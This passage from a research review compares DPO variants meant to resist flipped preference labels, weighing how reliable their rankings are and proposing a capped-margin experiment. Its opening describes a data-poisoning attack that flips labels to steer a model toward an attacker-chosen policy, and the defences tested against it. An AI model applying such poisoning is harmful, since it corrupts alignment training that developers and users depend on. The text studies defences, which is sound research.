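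A second attack chose flips that would pull the model towards a policy picked by the attacker. Against this attack, Yang and colleagues added a penalty on the squared distance of the model's weights from those of the reference model. A control trained on the same flipped data with the same penalty, but with no pairs removed, reached a divergence of 0.130. The divergence was 0.118 when suspect pairs were removed and 0.123 when they were given less weight. Removing suspect pairs therefore reduced the divergence by 9% beyond the penalty alone, a much smaller advantage than in the first attack.

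Like a fixed-improvement target, the penalty restrains the whole model without identifying which labels are wrong, and it has a similar drawback. In the first attack, adding the penalty made both defences worse. Across three datasets, the penalised defences were closer than plain DPO to the clean-label model when 20 to 30% of labels were flipped. At lower rates, the distortion from the defences could outweigh the damage from the attack. The measure treats DPO on clean labels as ideal, so a method that improved on DPO would also score worse.

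### How far to trust the rankings

Chowdhury and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *Learning Where It Matters* each introduced a method and reported that it did best in most of their own tests, so results from other groups are a useful check. rDPO matched clean-label training on IMDb with 40% flips, but in Liu and colleagues' Pythia experiment it beat DPO by only about one point at 30%. Dr. DPO has done better as a baseline, with two groups promoting other methods both finding that it beat DPO at every rate of random flips they tested.

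Tuning can also favour the new method. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε on HH-RLHF, chose the one that gave rDPO the best preference accuracy, and used the same value for cDPO. But a larger ε strengthens rDPO's push and weakens cDPO's, so cDPO might have done better with a different ε, or with the same ε and a smaller β.

Liu and colleagues set each baseline's own parameters according to its original paper, but chose CompassDPO's by comparing settings on the test set used for the main results. CompassDPO scored well over a wide range of settings, so choosing them this way probably added little to its lead. They also give no value of ε for cDPO or rDPO, so we can't tell what target cDPO had or whether that target changed with the flip rate.

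Some methods benefit from information that a developer would not normally have. rDPO's theory requires the true flip rate, and Yang and colleagues gave their main defence the exact number of flipped labels. IPO, Dr. DPO and GAPO do not need either number, although each has other parameters to set.

The quality of the labels before flipping also matters. HH-RLHF already contains many doubtful labels, so the random-flip results for Pythia on that dataset may cover a narrower and noisier range than the stated flip rates suggest. PKU-SafeRLHF seems cleaner, although the low estimate of its noise comes from a single paper.

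Higher preference accuracy also doesn't always mean better answers. Chowdhury and colleagues report a strong correlation between accuracy on clean data and average reward, but the two diverged in Luo and colleagues' Qwen runs. The HH-RLHF results for GAPO use only accuracy, which ignores the size of the margins, so they would have been a poor test of cDPO's and IPO's targets even if the study had included those losses.

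Few of the comparisons are based on repeated training runs. The main safety results from Liu and colleagues include no estimate of variation between runs. DPO's accuracy under length-dependent flips even rises from 51.7% to 54.3% when the flip rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Differences of one or two points between DPO, cDPO and IPO could easily change in another run. The double-digit leads of Dr. DPO and CompassDPO in safety training are much harder to attribute to chance.

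### What a matched test would need

None of these studies varies only whether the loss has a finite target. Liu and colleagues come closest, because they kept β, the learning rate and the number of epochs the same. Im and Li also ran DPO, IPO and the hinge loss side by side but did not rank them. Even with these settings matched, cDPO and IPO differ from DPO in how strongly they raise the margin when it is below their targets, and their targets differ from each other.

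A cleaner test would leave DPO's loss unchanged up to a chosen margin c and make it flat beyond that:

−log σ(min(m, c))

A pair would receive the same push as in DPO until its margin reached c, and none above that. In the earlier example with 20% flips and one shared margin, a cap of 2.20 would leave that margin at DPO's value of 1.39, while cDPO with the same target would lower it to 1.05. The cap would still stop the model from fitting any single wrong label beyond 2.20, so the test would separate the benefit of limiting memorisation from the harm of a weaker push on the other pairs.

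The control used by Yang and colleagues is a good model because it keeps the data and the penalty the same and changes only the treatment of suspect pairs. A test of the cap would compare several values of c with plain DPO at the same β and learning rate, and repeat each run. Training would also have to continue long enough for margins on the training pairs to pass the cap. In a one-epoch run where they never reach it, the capped and uncapped losses would produce the same model.

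Saving checkpoints during training would let the same experiment test early stopping. Of the comparisons here, only the IMDb results show answer quality at several points during training on flipped labels, and those runs covered fewer than two passes through the data.
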